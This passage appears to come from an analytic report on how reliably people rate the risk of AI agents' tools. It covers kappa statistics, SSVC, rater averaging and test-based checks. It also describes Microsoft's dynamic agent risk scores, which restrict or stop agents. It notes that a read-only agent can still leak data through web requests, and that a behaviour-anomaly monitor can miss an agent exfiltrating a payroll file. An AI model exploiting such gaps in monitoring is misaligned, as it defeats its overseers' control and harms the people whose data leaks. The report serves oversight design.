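When ratings have an error of one point, tiers catch 78% of the high-risk tools with 19% of the review work. Raters with an error of two points, whose ICC would be only 0.5, still do much better than chance. The 240 tools they send for review include 108 high-risk ones, while a random selection of 240 would include about 38. Most mistakes also occur near the cutoff of 7.0, where they matter least. A rater with an error of one point misses half of the tools at exactly 7.0 but only about 2% of those at 9.0.

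This is a good defence of tiers against the objection that raters disagree, but it is less convincing when the errors all go the same way. In the last row, a bias of one point causes more misses than doubling the random error does, and checking whether raters agree would not reveal it. Shared blind spots, such as trust in a false tool description, can be even worse. Makers who understate the risk of their own products are therefore a bigger problem for tier-based rules than honest raters who disagree.

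Abandoning tiers wouldn't remove every cut-off, because even a uniform rule needs a boundary around what it covers. Under the AI Act, for example, people have to decide whether a program is an AI system before they can ask whether it is high-risk, and the Commission has issued separate guidelines on the first question.

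## What makes ratings more consistent, and at what cost?

Several methods make ratings of agent tools more consistent, but most take more time or lose detail, and some make the ratings less accurate. Raters agree most about facts they can look up, such as whether a backup exists, and least about how much harm could result, which is usually what a company most wants to know.

### Questions with observable answers

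Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision tree for software flaws, replaces a score with a short series of questions. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed it as a testable alternative to CVSS. The version that CISA (2022) published for US government bodies and critical infrastructure has four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
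|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence of it, a public method exists, attackers are using it |
| How much control or information does an attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| Can an attacker automate the early steps of an attack? | No, yes |
| How much would an attack harm essential work and public well-being? | Low, medium, high |

The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from "track" (fix the flaw on the usual schedule) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

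CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes how the team that developed SSVC tested an early version of it. Six analysts each rated nine flaws twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organization using it. They worked alone from the same information sheet, then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers.

| Question | Options | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
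| State of exploitation | 3 | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 3 | 0.48 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 2 | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organization's mission | 5 | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 5 | 0.12 |
| Final recommendation for the user | 4 | 0.30 |
| Final recommendation for the supplier | 4 | 0.23 |

The analysts agreed well about exploitation partly because the sheet described it. The 0.81 measures how similarly they read that evidence, not whether they would have found it themselves. CERT/CC deliberately gave all the analysts the same information because, in informal trials, people who disagreed about a result had often pictured different situations. Even with the same sheet, the analysts didn't agree well about safety and mission.

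Kappa makes these results look somewhat worse than they were, because it ignores the order of the levels. No two analysts were more than one step apart on a supplier recommendation. But five of the six analysts were authors of SSVC, so outsiders would probably have agreed less. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the test, and dropped the question about value to the supplier because it saw no clear way to fix it. It didn't repeat the test, so the pilot can't show whether the changes helped.

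A company could ask similar questions about the office assistant's tools, such as whether a tool can send data to an outside address, whether the system saves a copy before each edit, and whether anyone has restored a file from one of those copies. Reviewers can check the answers. But asking only these kinds of questions would leave out how much harm a mistake would do, just as removing safety and mission from SSVC to improve its kappa would.

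### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Taken to its extreme, this approach produces a rule such as "rate every tool that writes as high-risk". Suppose a company has 100 tools, 40 of which can write. Twenty of the 100 are truly high-risk, of which 14 can write and six can only read, such as one that opens the payroll. Suppose also that two reviewers judge each tool individually, are each right 85% of the time, and make independent mistakes.

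| | Judge each tool | Rate every write tool "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on which the reviewers agree | 74.5% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 1 |
| High-risk tools caught, out of 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Other tools wrongly rated high, out of 80 | 12 | 26 |
| Correct ratings | 85% | 68% |

The rule gives perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) but twice as many wrong ratings, so the kappa is not evidence that the rule works. The rule may still be the better choice for a company whose reviewers would be right less than 68% of the time, or one that doesn't have the resources to examine every tool.

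Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs shows the same weakness. The read/write rule missed 11 of the 29 harmful actions. It would also have requested approval in all but 118 of the 770 successful runs without an attack. A rule based on severity would have left 312 of those runs uninterrupted, but it missed more of the harmful actions.

### Worked examples and training

An anchor is a worked example that fixes a point on a scale. A company's guide might state that a lunch invitation to a colleague scores 2 and an email sending the payroll file to a stranger scores 9. Reviewers can then place other emails between the two.

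There is little evidence on the effect of anchors alone, but some on training and shared practice. In *To Err is Machine* (2024), three raters classified mistakes in language models' reasoning about software flaws. They revised their categories after working through a third, half and all of the data, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Because they developed the categories on the same examples, the result doesn't show how well a newcomer would do with only the written guide.

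Training can also fail on the questions that matter most for risk. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models to Analyze Software Supply* (2023), pairs of analysts practised on articles about security failures until they agreed consistently, but when they then classified the impacts of other failures, their kappa was only 0.34. The researchers accepted either analyst's answer as correct, which avoided having to settle disagreements but set a looser standard.

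Anchor examples take time to write, and they can mislead reviewers. If an example is wrong, reviewers will repeat the mistake for every similar tool. An example can also rely on an unstated assumption about the setting. Reviewers who learn that deleting a record scores 4 may not realize that the example's writer assumed the database had backups.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging cancels some of the raters' random errors. The psychiatrists who scored AI replies had an ICC of about 0.27, so 73% of the variation in their scores came from the raters and noise. Averaging three raters leaves the real differences between replies unchanged but divides the noise by three, so the reliability of the average is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73/3) = 0.53. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of raters:

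Reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. The last column of the table assumes five minutes per rating.

| Raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.27 | If it is 0.60 | Time to rate 1,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 83 hours |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 250 hours |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 417 hours |
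| 11 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 917 hours |

A company would need 11 raters as unreliable as the psychiatrists to reach a combined reliability of 0.80, but only three raters with an individual reliability of 0.60. Improving the questions first may therefore be cheaper than adding raters.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports gains of this size from averaging four raters. Reliability rose from 0.28 to 0.61 on its least reliable scale and from 0.82 to 0.95 on its most reliable. These gains aren't independent evidence for the formula, because the standard calculation of an ICC for averages already contains it. One of the four raters scored consistently higher than the others on the main scale. The researchers used medians, which a single unusual rater shifts less than it shifts averages.

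Comparing a new rater with an average of other raters' scores can make the new rater look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.40 on one of the three qualities they scored, while AI judges reached at least 0.63 on all three when compared with the experts' average. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the AI judges did better than the experts, because averaging had removed some of the noise in the experts' scores.

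The Spearman-Brown formula treats disagreement as noise around one right answer, so it can be misleading when raters hold different principles. Suppose half of a company's reviewers put privacy first and score the file tool 9, while the other half worry mainly about lost work and score it 3. A large panel drawn evenly from both groups will average about 6, a score that none of them would give. If scores of 7 or more require approval, the tool will run freely, and the company will have adopted the second group's policy without choosing it. A panel with three privacy reviewers for every reviewer from the other group would average 7.5 and require approval for the same tool.

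Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises". The psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers argue that a larger panel would not resolve these differences. A company in this position has to decide which principle its ratings should follow, or publish separate scores for privacy and lost work.

### Publishing the parts and the range

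Recording the answers behind a rating makes disagreements easier to trace. CERT/CC's analysts wrote down their answer to each question and the evidence for it. When they rated a flaw in an insulin pump, some chose a level of mission impact two steps away from the level others chose, and nobody chose the level in between. CERT/CC suspected that its description of the scenario had at least partly caused this split. It could not have found the problem from the final recommendations alone.

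A company can also publish the range of ratings. It can write "medium if the system saves a copy first, critical if it doesn't", or report that two reviewers chose "medium" and one chose "critical". Either is more useful than an unexplained "high".

A rule still needs a single level, so someone has to decide which end of the range counts. Using the highest rating is cautious, but it means more tools need approval. In the earlier example with random errors, a tool with a true score of 6.5 would have a 67% chance of needing approval if the highest of three ratings counted, compared with 31% for a single rating. Publishing the details can also help attackers, for example by revealing which databases have no backups, so a company might share them only with customers and auditors.

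### Settling disputes once

A named person or committee can decide a disputed question, such as whether an automatic notification makes an edit irreversible, and record the reasons for later reviewers. European device authorities do this through the Helsinki procedure. Reviewers then don't have to repeat the same argument for every tool. But they will also apply a bad decision to every similar tool, so a company needs a way to reopen decisions.

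When one person settles every case, the final labels can look more certain than they are. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a single reviewer decided the labels of 1,200 incidents. Working blind, the reviewer disagreed with the consensus of AI models 75% of the time, but overrode it in the final labels for only 553 incidents. If both figures cover the same incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Without a second reviewer, it is hard to tell whether these switches corrected real mistakes or the reviewer deferred to the models too readily.

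CERT/CC's analysts handled this better by keeping their original answers on record and adding any new ones after the discussion. A company that does the same can have one official rating and still know how much its reviewers disagreed beforehand.

### Testing instead of judging

A company can settle some disagreements by running the tool instead of convening a committee. To rate "delete record", it could connect the tool to a copy of the customer database, delete a record, and try to restore it using only the agent's own account.

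Tests of this kind can be far more repeatable than human judgment. Waghmare and Sufi reran their 16 Git and database scenarios from fresh copies and got the same results. They argue that a claim that an action is reversible should be specific enough for a test to disprove, and should state what the action changes, what the system has saved, who can restore it and under what conditions. The test should also check that undoing the agent's work preserves what other people have done since.

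Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its classification rules, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules. As they acknowledge, the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

A copy also leaves out much of the real setting. It can't show whether a client has already read an email or how much damage a leaked contract would do. If the copy has no connection to the company's email system, the test won't reveal that deleting a record sends the customer a notice. Testing is therefore best suited to checking whether an action can be reversed and whether it has hidden side effects, and people still have to judge severity.

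### Scores that change with the agent

A rating can become wrong when a tool, its permissions or the agent's model changes, so each of these changes should prompt a new rating. Microsoft goes further and rates agents continuously, using controls announced in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). One of these controls, Dynamic Agent Risk, gives each agent a score that rises when its behavior drifts from what its user or organization intended, according to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026). As the score rises, the agent may first be limited to reading, without being able to change anything. The system can also hold high-impact actions for a person's approval, and it isolates or stops the agent at the highest scores.

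This can catch a change that a yearly review would miss. But leaving an agent with read access isn't always safe, since it may still be able to leak data through web requests.

According to Microsoft's documentation, its identity system, Entra, learns an agent's normal activity and then looks for departures from it, such as access to unfamiliar resources, a jump in sign-ins or failed attempts to reach something off limits. A score based on these signals measures how unusual an agent's behavior is, not how much harm it could do. An assistant that has always had access to the payroll file and an email tool may look normal until it sends the file to a stranger, while one that starts a legitimate new task may look suspicious.

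Even within Microsoft, "risk" has several meanings. For user accounts, Microsoft defines the risk level as its confidence that an unauthorized party knows the account's credentials. In an online discussion that Microsoft (2026) hosted in May, an employee described a "risky agent" as one whose behavior suggests it is more likely to expose sensitive data or break policy. A customer then asked whether any documentation explained this.

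Microsoft does not appear to have published error rates for its agent scores or any comparison with later incidents. Entra lets administrators mark an alert as a false positive, which could help measure false alarms. Measuring how often the scores miss a risk would require saving them as they change and checking what the agent's score was before each incident.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which forecasts the exploitation of software flaws, shows that such a check is possible. EPSS updates its forecasts daily, but frequent updates don't guarantee a timely warning. Hellsten and colleagues cite research in which an average of 677 flaws changed score each day. They also cite a study by Koscinski and colleagues in which more than 22% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before attackers used them.

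Continuous scores also make agreement harder to check. Two auditors who look at the same agent on different days may see different scores, so each score needs a date and a record of the signals it was based on.

### A study that would measure reliability

The following study would measure how reliably people rate agent tools. It would take about 300 hours of raters' time at five minutes per rating.

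| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Tools | 240, half drawn at random from a public catalogue and half chosen because they write, spend money or reach sensitive data |
| Contexts | Three versions of each tool: the description alone, the description with facts about a low-stakes deployment, and the description with facts about a high-stakes one |
| Raters | 12 security specialists and 12 people who build or run agents |
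| Ratings | Two raters from each group for every version; each rater sees 120 tools, each in one version only |
| Blinding | Raters work alone and see no toolmaker's labels, AI ratings or ratings by other people |
| Repeat | After four months, each rater rates 30 of the same items again from unchanged information |
| Outside check | Testers run 60 of the tools in copies of the described deployments and record the effects |

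Rating only a few tools gives very uncertain estimates of agreement. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared one person's severity ratings of 18 defects with those of a panel of AI models. Kappa was 0.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 (almost no agreement beyond chance) to 0.811 (almost perfect agreement). With 240 tools and a two-level rating, a kappa of 0.38 between two raters would have an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.51. The researchers should report the random and chosen halves of the sample separately, because kappa depends on how many dangerous tools a sample contains.

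The three contexts would help explain why raters disagree. If raters agree much more once they have facts about the deployment, missing information is the main problem, and companies should supply it. If they still disagree, the cause may be an unclear scale or different principles. Comparing agreement among security specialists, among developers, and between the two groups would show whether the professions apply different standards.

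Waghmare and Sufi add that raters need a fixed rule about which effects count and enough evidence about each tool. Raters should also record their separate judgments of severity, likelihood and reversibility before choosing a level.

The analysis should separate three kinds of disagreement, as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) does for AI judges. Raters may rank the tools differently, give them different scores, or be consistently stricter or more lenient than others. Adjusting the scores can correct for a strict rater, but not for one who ranks the tools in a different order. AI models could rate the same 720 versions, which would provide the missing direct comparison between models and people.

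The outside check would cover reversibility and side effects, but researchers can test severity judgments only against real incidents, and they will need many. When *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis* compared an expert ranking of AI security risks with incident data, kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval is too wide to show whether the experts did better than chance. The researchers should therefore keep the original ratings and compare them with incident reports over several years.
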